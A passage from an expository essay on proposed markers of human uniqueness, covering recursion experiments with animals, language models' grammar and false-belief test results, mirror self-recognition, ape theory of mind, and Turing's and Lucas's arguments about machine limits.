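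They therefore proposed a much smaller marker. They divided the language faculty into a broad part, which includes hearing, control of the voice and a stock of concepts, and a narrow part, the core system that builds sentences. Their hypothesis, which they called tentative and testable, was that animals share most or all of the broad part, and that the narrow part consists only of recursion and is unique to humans.

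They also drew on how chimpanzees learn numbers. Chimpanzees can learn to match the numerals up to nine with the right quantities, but this takes thousands of trials, and the last numeral takes as long as the first. A child who has mastered three or four numbers realizes that the list continues by adding one each time. They admitted that teaching may explain some of this difference, because children usually learn to recite the numbers before learning what they mean, and the chimpanzees had no such list.

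Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) agreed that animal communication lacks recursion but argued that recursion also occurs in human vision, so it cannot be the one development that gave humans language. That same year, the linguist Daniel Everett argued that Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no clauses inside clauses. If he is right, some normal humans do not use the supposed marker. Defenders replied that the proposal concerns what people can learn, not what every language contains. This is reasonable, since the proposal was about a capacity from the start.

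The 2002 paper's proposal is harder to refute than it looks, because it left open that animals might use recursion for something other than communication, such as navigation or keeping track of social relationships. A bird that recognized nested patterns would therefore not clearly contradict it. Most experimenters tested the simpler claim that no animal can handle such patterns at all.

### Starlings and the problem of counting

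The experiments used two patterns built from two kinds of sound, A and B. (AB)ⁿ repeats the pair AB n times, giving ABAB when n is 2 and ABABAB when n is 3. AⁿBⁿ has n A's followed by n B's, giving AABB and AAABBB for the same values of n.

A listener can check ABAB by noticing only which sound follows which. Checking AAABBB requires remembering the number of A's, and if that number has no limit, no device with a fixed amount of memory can do it. The pattern also grows longer when another AB goes between the A and the B, turning AB into AABB, just as a sentence grows when a speaker puts a clause in the middle.

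Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser played sequences of syllables to people and to cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys. The sequences followed two patterns, one of which alternated between male and female voices. The people learned both patterns. According to *Structured Sequence Learning*, the tamarins noticed violations only of the alternating one.

In *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006) had more success with European starlings. They built their sequences from eight "rattles" and eight "warbles" in the song of one male, and rewarded each bird for responding to one pattern and ignoring the other. Nine of eleven birds learned to tell AABB from ABAB, though it took them about 30,000 trials on average. The team tested four of these birds further, and all four could classify new sequences of the same kinds, as well as sequences of six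 and eight sounds after training only on sequences of four.

The team used test sequences to rule out several shortcuts the birds might have used, such as listening only to the first two sounds. A bird using that shortcut would treat ABBA like ABAB, and the starlings did not. The team also played sequences with unequal numbers of A and B sounds, such as AAABB, and the birds did not treat these like AABB. The team concluded that the ability to classify recursive patterns is not uniquely human.

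But counting would also explain this result, because a bird could compare the number of A's with the number of B's without nesting one pair inside another. AABB doesn't match each A with a particular B, the way "The cat the dog chased ran" matches each noun with a verb. People take such shortcuts too. De Vries et al. (2008) trained people on similar sequences and found that they seemed to count or listen for repetitions, with no sign that they had learned the nesting.

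Gentner and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler grammar, "however heavily contrived", could always account for a finite set of test sequences, and noted that tests on humans have the same problem. Ten Cate, van Heijningen and Zuidema replied that designing an experiment to exclude simple rules "remains a challenge". Their own work with songbirds suggested that such rules could explain the discrimination.

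### Brackets for monkeys and crows

Brackets supply the missing pairs, because each opening bracket has its own closing one. In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) showed their subjects four brackets scattered on a touchscreen and trained them to touch the brackets in the order { ( ) } or { [ ] }. The test then combined the two inner pairs, ( ) and [ ], which the subjects had never seen together, and the experimenters rewarded any order. A subject who had learned the nesting would give a nested answer such as ( [ ] ), while one who had learned only to touch opening brackets before closing ones would cross the pairs half the time, as in ( [ ) ]. Random touching would produce a nested answer about 8 percent of the time.

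American adults gave nested answers in 93 percent of trials. Adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, did so in 63 percent, and American children aged three and four in 43 percent. The three macaques nested the pairs in 26 percent of trials and crossed them just as often, so they had probably learned only the positions. After training on two more lists, the monkeys gave 49 nested answers and 19 crossed ones. Two of them favored nesting, while the third set the pairs side by side. When the experimenters introduced new brackets, only one monkey, Beyoncé, clearly preferred nesting to crossing, by 34 answers to 16.

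*Recursive sequence generation in crows* (Liao, Brecht and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with two carrion crows. Without extra training, the crows gave 80 nested answers, such as { [ ] }, and 38 crossed ones in 212 trials, about as well as the children did. With three pairs, they nested all three in 579 of 1,343 trials and crossed them in only 14. In some trials, two of the pairs had held the same position in training, so the crows could not order them by remembering position. They still nested the pairs in 31 percent of these trials, far more often than chance.

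In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, the psychologist Arnaud Rey objected that the experimenters had drawn a border around the closing brackets, so the animals could have learned that bordered shapes come last. Diana Liao correctly answered that this rule alone would produce as many crossed answers as nested ones. But another simple mechanism does produce nesting. An animal that has learned which brackets go together, and has just touched ( and then [, may find ] easiest to recall because it touched its partner most recently, which leaves ) for the end.

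Rey's own experiment with baboons supports this explanation. The baboons learned pairs of symbols. When they then saw the first members of two pairs, they tended to choose the partner of the more recent one first, although they had never been trained in nested order. Chomsky did not accept either bracket study as evidence of recursion, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists suggest a new layer to crows’ cognitive complexity*.

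People may not even solve the task by a special method. Programmers usually handle nested brackets with a *stack*, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, found no evidence that adults use one. The adults' errors and the timing of their touches suggested that they kept the items in their original order and searched from the beginning each time. The adults also found crossed sequences easier than nested ones.

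That paper also explains how far such sequences are from language. In the sentence about the cat, "the dog chased" identifies which cat ran, but an inner pair of brackets adds no information about the outer pair. The crows and at least one monkey are good evidence that producing nested sequences is not unique to humans, but much weaker evidence that an animal can use a clause as a speaker does.

### Meaning in bonobo calls

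Brackets and rattles have no meaning, and the order of sounds in birdsong may have none either. *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* reports that most of the bird species tested notice when a recording breaks the rules of their song, but that there is little evidence that those rules affect meaning. In human grammar, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, a property called *compositionality*.

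Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for compositionality in wild bonobos. Mélissa Berthet made 700 recordings over five months in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, noting about 300 details of the situation for each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team used these details to place calls and combinations of calls on a map, where those with similar uses lie close together. They then compared the position of each combination with the positions of the calls in it.

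Four bonobo call combinations were compositional, and together they used all seven of the common call types. In three of them, the meaning was more than the sum of the parts. The University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* illustrates the difference with two phrases. A "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, so the meanings add up, which linguists call trivial compositionality. A "bad dancer" need not be a bad person, because "bad" modifies "dancer", which makes the phrase nontrivially compositional. Bonobos, for instance, combine a peep with a whistle in tense social situations, although a whistle alone seems to mean something like "let's stay together".

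Simon Townsend, the senior author, said in Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that bonobo communication is orders of magnitude less complex than human language. Berthet said the team does not yet know exactly what the nontrivial combinations mean. The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested that they might be idioms, like "break a leg", whose meaning does not come from their parts at all. The team thinks this is unlikely because the combinations are still related in meaning to the calls in them. Thom Scott-Phillips, another outside scientist, doubted the method and suspected that the chemical signals of bacteria would meet most of its criteria.

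If the result holds up, it refutes the claim that animals have no nontrivial compositionality. It doesn't show that bonobos have an open-ended grammar, since nobody has shown that they can use one combination as part of a larger one.

### Language models

Chomsky's ideas also shaped early attempts to make computers use language. In the 1960s and 1970s, programmers wrote out the rules of grammar by hand, which was slow and produced brittle programs (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A language model has no such rules built in and must learn grammar from its training text. In 2002, Hauser and colleagues wrote that no known "general learning mechanism" could acquire a natural language from examples alone, and that the prospects of finding one seemed "rather dim".

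Chomsky repeated his doubts in a 2023 opinion piece in the *New York Times*, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. His example was the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. Adding "Bill" to the end makes John the one who won't talk. Chomsky wrote that programs like ChatGPT might well misread the shorter sentence to mean that John refuses to talk to people. Readers tried the sentence, and Asterisk reports that ChatGPT could give the correct meaning.

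The example failed, but one sentence is a weak test. Linguists have discussed this one since the 1980s, so ChatGPT's training data may well have included explanations of it. Systematic experiments are better evidence if they test people and machines in the same way.

Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match verbs to nouns across nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", for example, "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys", despite the other nouns in between. People did better on the hard cases, but Millière and Rathkopf (2024) note in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given no examples.

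Andrew Lampinen then gave language models a few worked examples in the prompt, because the people had received practice. With these examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. The original result reflected the models' unfamiliarity with the task, much as the results of early string-pulling experiments reflected the shape of gibbons' hands.

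The method of testing can matter just as much. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing a language model's grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better English, and they measured which one it gave a higher probability. The probabilities often showed more knowledge of grammar than the answers did, so a model, like most people, can follow a rule that it fails to report when asked.

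Newer models can also analyze grammar explicitly. In the 2023 piece Chomsky wrote that programs like ChatGPT "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". In 2025 Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes reported that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, could draw the tree diagrams that linguists use to show sentence structure. It could also recognize a clause nested in the middle of a sentence and add another layer. The older models they tested were much worse at the diagrams. This is harder to dismiss as mimicry than fluent text is, because the model had to describe the structure of particular sentences the researchers gave it.

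In 2002, Hauser and colleagues doubted that general learning mechanisms could learn grammar from limited data, as children do. Language models are fairly general learning mechanisms, and they have learned grammar from examples. This undermines much of the doubt but not all of it, because the largest models read thousands of times more words than a child hears. Millière reviews evidence that models can learn hierarchical structure even from a realistic amount of text, but calls it tentative. It therefore remains plausible that a child could not learn a language so quickly without some inborn constraints.

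Chomsky's supporters also reply that language models do not explain human language, however well they use it, just as airplanes explain little about how birds fly. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who also worked on the 2020 bracket study, argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach. The linguist Roni Katzir answered that the models are poor theories of human linguistic knowledge.

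The debate depends partly on whether the models share human limits on language learning. Linguists think that people can't naturally learn some conceivable languages, such as one that forms questions by reversing the word order. If a model learns these as easily as English, we can learn little from it about why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 had more trouble with several impossible languages than with English. In 2025 Imry Ziv, Katzir and colleagues tested more languages and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one. The evidence is mixed, and both studies used a model that is small and by now very old.

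Even if Katzir is right, his objection is about what models can teach us about people, and it doesn't imply any limit on the sentences a machine can produce or analyze. A separate argument, often illustrated with a thought experiment about an octopus, is that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the words mean. Humans are still the only animals known to use open-ended grammar, but machines now use it too.

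## Theory of mind, memory and culture, from 1970 onward

Around the time linguists were debating whether apes had grammar, psychologists began to test whether animals are aware of themselves or of other minds. In *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970), the American psychologist Gordon Gallup described a test that requires no language.

### Animals at the mirror

Gallup tested four wild-born chimpanzees, according to *Simian Selves*, a 2026 history of such research. He housed them separately and gave each a full-length mirror for ten days. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito write in *The Mirror Test* that the chimpanzees first displayed at the reflection as if it were a stranger, but after a few days began using it to look at their own faces and bodies. Gallup then anesthetized them and painted an eyebrow and an ear of each with red dye that they could not smell or feel. When they woke, they seldom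 touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, and then they touched them often. The monkeys he tested did not touch their marks often when they had the mirror.

Recognizing oneself in a mirror was therefore not unique to humans, but for years it seemed limited to humans and great apes. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli reported that two Asian elephants could use a mirror to find hidden food but showed no sign of recognizing themselves. His mirror was much smaller than an elephant and stood outside the bars. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss put a mirror 2.5 meters square inside an enclosure at the Bronx Zoo, where three elephants could touch it and look behind it. As *Legal Personhood for Animals* recounts, one of them, Happy, passed the mark test by reaching up with her trunk to a white cross on her head that she could see only in the mirror.

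The mirror test also had to be adapted for other species. Dolphins have no hands to touch a mark, as Nautilus' *What do animals see in a mirror* points out, so Reiss and Lori Marino recorded whether a dolphin turned its marked side toward the mirror. Rhesus monkeys usually ignore a dab of dye, but *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (2010) reported that monkeys with surgical implants on their heads used a mirror to examine the implants, presumably because the implants interested them more than dye.

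Species that pass the mirror test now include magpies and, more doubtfully, the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off other fish. The wrasse result is in doubt because the mark that researchers gave it looked like a parasite. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, added belugas, although only one of their four whales passed, and in only one of several mark tests.

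People can also fail the mirror test. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only 2 of 82 Kenyan children, aged between 18 months and six years, touched or removed a mark they could see in a mirror. Failing doesn't show that a six-year-old lacks a sense of self. The children may not have known what the experimenter expected of them, and the same could be true of many animals that fail.

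### What chimpanzees know about others

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others. David Premack, who had taught the chimpanzee Sarah to use plastic chips as words, coined the term with Guy Woodruff in 1978. They showed Sarah films of a man trying to get bananas that were out of reach, followed by photographs of things he might do next. She picked the photograph that solved his problem in 21 of 24 trials, and they concluded that she understood what he wanted.

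Sarah might instead have picked what she would have done herself. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers replied that false beliefs would make a better test, because a person with a false belief acts on the belief and not on the facts. Psychologists soon devised such tests for children. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) describes the best known, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The experimenter asks where Sally will think the marble is, and most children do not reliably answer "the basket" until they are about four.

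Chimpanzees at first did badly on much easier tests. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg for food from two people, only one of whom could see them. In one test, one person had a bucket over her head while the other held a bucket next to hers. The chimpanzees begged more from a person facing them than from one facing away, but otherwise they begged from both about equally often.

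Brian Hare and colleagues suspected that the task was the problem, since chimpanzees are more used to competing for food than to receiving it from helpful strangers. In 2000 they let a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one into a room with two pieces of food, one hidden from the dominant animal by a barrier. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece. By 2008 Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but probably not that others can be wrong.

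Researchers may have underestimated chimpanzees' grasp of pointing for a similar reason. Chimpanzees' failures in decades of tests led to an influential claim that they do not understand when a person points to help them. But *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026) found that nine chimpanzees could use pointing to find hidden food if the person also called their names and imitated chimpanzee food calls, but failed without these sounds.

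### False beliefs on film

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) provided the first good evidence that apes understand false beliefs. The researchers showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes, a method others had developed for infants. In one film, a person in an ape costume hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. The costumed person then moves to the other haystack and later runs away, and the man misses at least the last move. When he returns, he walks down the middle, giving no hint of which haystack he will search. An ape watching the film that understands his mistake should look at the haystack where he last saw the costumed person, even though the ape knows nobody is there.

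Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the correct one, which could easily be chance. In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the correct box, which is less likely to be chance. When the team combined the results for the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the preference was clear.

But the apes may have predicted behavior without any notion of belief, by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues conceded that this objection applies to every test in which an object changes place.

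Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tried to exclude such rules in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They let 47 apes examine a cloth barrier up close. Some apes had an opaque barrier and others a see-through mesh, but the two looked identical from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. The man's behavior didn't show whether he could see through the barrier, so an ape could judge this only from its own experience of it.

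The apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while the others showed no preference. But the groups did not differ in where they looked first, the main measure in the earlier study. In the opaque group, seven apes looked first at the expected box and six at the other. The result is some evidence, though not strong, that the apes were not just following a simple rule about behavior. Even a clear result would not have shown whether apes think about what a person believes or only about what he has seen.

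Studies of infants have also weakened confidence in the method. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* repeated the infant experiment that the ape team had copied, testing 160 two-year-olds with two of the original researchers taking part. Only about half of the children looked to the correct place, even when they did not have to consider anyone's beliefs. The ape films were more exciting and may have worked better. Most of the evidence from apes comes from an overlapping group of researchers, though some of it uses a different method. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reported that apes helped a person differently depending on whether he was right about where an object was.

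### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their companions have not noticed it. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos for a similar ability under controlled conditions. One of them, Kanzi, had earlier learned to follow spoken requests. Each bonobo watched someone hide food under one of three cups. A human partner sat behind a barrier that had a window in half of the test trials and was solid in the rest. The partner then wondered aloud for ten seconds where the food was, and the bonobo could point.

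Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that a bonobo pointed were more than three times as high when the partner had not seen the food, and they also pointed sooner in those trials. Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect.

The bonobos clearly responded to whether their partner had been able to see, but they may not have understood that he was ignorant. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, compared them to a prisoner who sees a stranger walk past the window and points to a key outside. The prisoner can do this without any idea of what the stranger knows. Royka and Santos suggested testing whether a bonobo is surprised when an ignorant person finds food on the first try among fifty hiding places. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agreed that their experiment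 alone could not rule out this reading, but thought apes' success in false-belief tests made it less likely.

In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the bonobos had learned when pointing would get them food. In practice trials they had always received the food without pointing, and the trials with a window looked similar. When the barrier was solid, a bonobo that did not point received food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the experiment, but that does not rule out learning in the practice trials, which came first. In an earlier study with more animals and no such practice, Tauzin's team found that human infants adjusted their pointing to what a partner knew and that apes did not.

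### Memory, planning and pretense

The psychologist Endel Tulving called the memory of particular past events *episodic memory* and thought only humans had it. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let western scrub jays bury peanuts and wax worms. The jays prefer worms, but worms rot. After four hours, the birds searched mostly where they had buried worms. After five days, birds that had learned that worms rot searched for the peanuts instead. They must have remembered what they had buried, where, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory because nobody can tell whether a jay relives the event.

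Jays also seem to plan. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) describes an experiment in which the birds stored more food in a room where they had previously found no breakfast than in one where they had found some. Other planning studies are less convincing. In 2017 researchers reported that ravens picked out a stone hours before they could use it to open a box of food. In Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*, the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already learned to associate that stone with a reward, so they may have chosen it without thinking ahead.

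The newest claim concerns pretense. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, adapted a pretend tea party that psychologists had used with children. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026) reports the results. When an experimenter poured real juice into one of two cups and asked where it was, Kanzi was right all 18 times. The experimenter then pretended to fill both cups from an empty pitcher, pretended to pour one back, and asked again. Kanzi chose the cup that still held imaginary juice in 34 of 50 trials, without any reward.

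When Kanzi, a bonobo, could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 78 percent of the time, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. This suggests he did not think the pretend juice was real. He also did better than chance with imaginary grapes. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, Povinelli suggested that Kanzi may just have picked the cup that the experimenter had not handled again. The choice between real and pretend juice does not rule this out. Tomasello told KSL, for *Can apes play pretend?*, that to be convinced he would need to see Kanzi pretend to pour something himself, but Kanzi died in 2025 at 44. Kanzi also grew up among people, so other bonobos may not share the ability.

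### False beliefs in language models

A language model can take a written false-belief test. In one item by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what is in the bag (popcorn) and another about what Sam believes is in it (chocolate).

In early 2023 Kosinski reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 93 percent of such items, about as well as a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, then made small changes to the stories. When he made the bag transparent, for example, the model still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It seemed to be giving the usual answer for that type of story.

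Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used a stricter test. He wrote 40 items, each with eight variants, including several in which the character's belief was true. A model had to get all eight right to solve an item, so one that gave the usual answer regardless of the details would have failed. The GPT-3.5 models now solved only 20 percent of the items, which suggests that Ullman's criticism of them was largely correct. But GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as a six-year-old.

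GPT-4 did even better on other tests, though the wording of a question could matter. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that it matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs and hints, but did badly on stories in which someone says something tactless without realizing it. It would not say whether the speaker knew, but it did very well when the team asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know.

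Researchers have since tested whether models use what they can infer. Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories for this purpose, including one in which a shopper picks up a sealed can of moldy chips. GPT-4o nearly always recognized that the shopper did not know about the mold, but it correctly predicted what she would do next only about half the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, got most of the predictions right. In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues called the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. In simple repeated games, the models they tested could often predict a partner's move but failed to choose the best response to it.

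Jared Moore and colleagues compared people with o1-preview in a 2025 study of persuasion. To succeed, a player had to find out what someone knew and wanted and then choose which facts to reveal. People did 11 percentage points better than the model, which often failed to ask for the information it needed. When the researchers gave people and the model that information at the start, the model did better, so it could plan what to reveal. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so this gap may have closed.

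The claim that no machine can pass a false-belief test is false. Newer models have weakened the narrower claim that models cannot make full use of what they infer about people, but it is still under discussion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) covers the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, and whether people and machines produce similar behavior in different ways. The behavior-reading objection also applies to models, because they could have learned from millions of stories that characters look for something where they last saw it.

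### What may still set humans apart

Humans can still differ greatly from other animals when a proposed marker of human uniqueness fails. Apes know something about what others see, and jays remember what they buried, but no other species writes novels. Scientists disagree about what explains these differences.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Povinelli argued in 2008 that Darwin was wrong to see only differences of degree between human and animal minds. They granted that animals notice relations they can perceive, such as whether two shapes match. In their view, only humans reason about relations between relations, which depend on the roles things play rather than how they look. For example, a key is to a lock as a can opener is to a can, although a key looks nothing like a can opener. They thought the same ability lets people reason about hidden causes and other minds.

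Some evidence supports Penn's team. Laland and Seed describe experiments in which chimpanzees and crows can learn to get food out of a tube without letting it drop into a trap. Most fail when the experimenter moves the trap so that it has no effect or even helps, whereas preschool children usually succeed. However, chimpanzees can match one pair of identical things to another such pair, and a mismatched pair to another mismatched pair, so they seem to recognize a relation between relations. Penn's team replied that an animal could do this by judging how varied each pair looks.

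The evidence for this difference is stronger for animals than for machines. In 2023 Holyoak, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of the analogy problems in their tests.

Suddendorf proposes two differences between humans and other animals. One is *nested scenario building*, the ability to imagine alternative situations, reflect on them and embed them in larger stories. The other is the urge to share one's thoughts. In Scientific American he describes how he and Jonathan Redshaw dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. Four-year-olds immediately put a hand under each exit. Apes and two-year-olds tended to cover only one, so they caught the reward half the time. Suddendorf admits that the apes may have been unmotivated or unable to coordinate both hands. In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees two pieces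 of food to protect from a human thief. The chimpanzees were more likely to guard both pieces when the thief might take either than when they could tell which one he would take. Chimpanzees may therefore be able to prepare for two possibilities, though this is much simpler than imagining a career or a novel.

Tomasello argues that humans are uniquely able and motivated to share goals and attention, and that this cooperation makes possible cumulative culture, the step-by-step improvement of inherited techniques. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the last and gave a better reward. After 30 hours with each group, only 1 of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children who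 did well were those who received the most help, through teaching, spoken instructions and imitation.

Several recent experiments challenge the idea that only human culture accumulates. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro released homing pigeons in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. With successive replacements, the routes home became more direct than those of birds that flew alone or kept the same partner. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn from trained bees to open a two-step box that no bee had solved alone. The same year, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that none of 66 chimpanzees solved a puzzle in three months, but 14 learned the solution after researchers trained one other animal in each of two groups. In the bee and chimpanzee experiments, people trained the first animals, so the results show only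 that animals can copy a solution too hard for them to invent.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded in 2024 that human culture is unique in being open-ended, not in being cumulative. They narrowed the original claim by conceding that other animals' traditions can improve. But a pigeon's route cannot improve once it is straight, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on human technology.

Other researchers doubt that any special ability explains the difference. In 2024 Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued that human intelligence comes from a general increase in *information capacity*, or how much a brain can take in, hold and process. On this view, greater capacity allowed humans to learn things that other primates could not, without needing separate new mechanisms for grammar and for understanding minds. A difference of degree in the brain could therefore produce behavior that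 looks different in kind.

Laland and Seed think that general capacity may well be part of what sets humans apart, but that direct comparisons have not yet established this. In 2007, for instance, a young chimpanzee beat university students at remembering where numerals had appeared on a screen. The students won once they had practiced as much as the chimpanzee.

They conclude that no single trait unique to humans explains why humans do so much better, and that every scientific claim to have isolated one has proved exaggerated. But they think humans are unusually good at many things at once, and that each ability strengthens the others. Language, for example, makes teaching easier and more accurate. Other species can rival humans at particular tasks, but none consistently outperforms them across many.

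## What machines were said to be unable to do, 1950 to 1997

Descartes had to imagine his machines, but by 1950 a few electronic computers existed, and people were already listing things that such machines would never do. The British mathematician Alan Turing answered these claims one by one in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He also proposed a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

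### Turing's list

In many of the objections, the critic granted that machines could do everything mentioned so far but insisted that they would never do X. Turing's examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humor, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new.

Turing noted that people usually gave no reasons for their claims about what machines could not do. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of those machines' limits came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, very few machines could store even a thousand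 digits.

This diagnosis explains why someone might believe a ceiling claim without good evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. The items on the list have fared differently. Machines now learn from experience, use words properly and make mistakes. Turing had expected the mistakes, and pointed out that any method of learning from experience will sometimes lead to a false conclusion. He distinguished such conclusions from faults in the machinery.

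Falling in love and enjoying strawberries are harder to judge because they concern what a machine feels, not only what it does. Turing suspected that many of the other items were also disguised claims about consciousness. When he described how a machine could do one of these things, people were seldom impressed, because they thought any mechanical method "rather base".

### Lovelace on originality

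The claim that machines never do anything new goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of Luigi Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, about a general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage designed but never completed. She added long notes of her own. In the most famous one, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what "we know how to order it to perform".

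Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines of her day and had not ruled out others that would think for themselves. He added that even Babbage's engine might have been capable of originality, because with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including an original one if one is possible.

Later critics turned Ada Lovelace's remark into a claim about what machines could never do. Some said a machine can never do anything really new, and Turing replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from what others taught them. Others said a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mainly because he was careless in working out what they would do.

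The reply about surprise is weak, because a machine can also surprise its owner by breaking down. Turing had a better argument. He thought his critics wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every rule in a program without knowing what the rules will lead to. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that his checkers program had learned to play better than he did. Lovelace would have pointed out that Samuel ordered it to learn, but he could not have ordered the individual moves. Go and mathematics later provided much stronger tests of originality.

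### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Unlike most who held that minds are not machines, the Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961) offered a proof. He argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that this conclusion follows from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which have a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved G, then G would be false, and Gödel showed that this cannot happen in a consistent system. So the system does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

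Lucas reasoned that a machine starts from definite assumptions and follows definite rules, so what it can prove corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. That system has a sentence G that the machine cannot prove but that we can see is true. He concluded that the machine is not a complete model of the mind. An engineer can add G to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with its own G. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever does so by some finite rule, and the enlarged system has its own unprovable sentence.

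Turing had already considered a similar argument. He replied that a person might outdo one machine in this way but never all machines at once, and that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pride in it. Lucas answered that he did not need to outdo them all, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must say it is some particular machine, and he needed to find only one thing that machine could not do.

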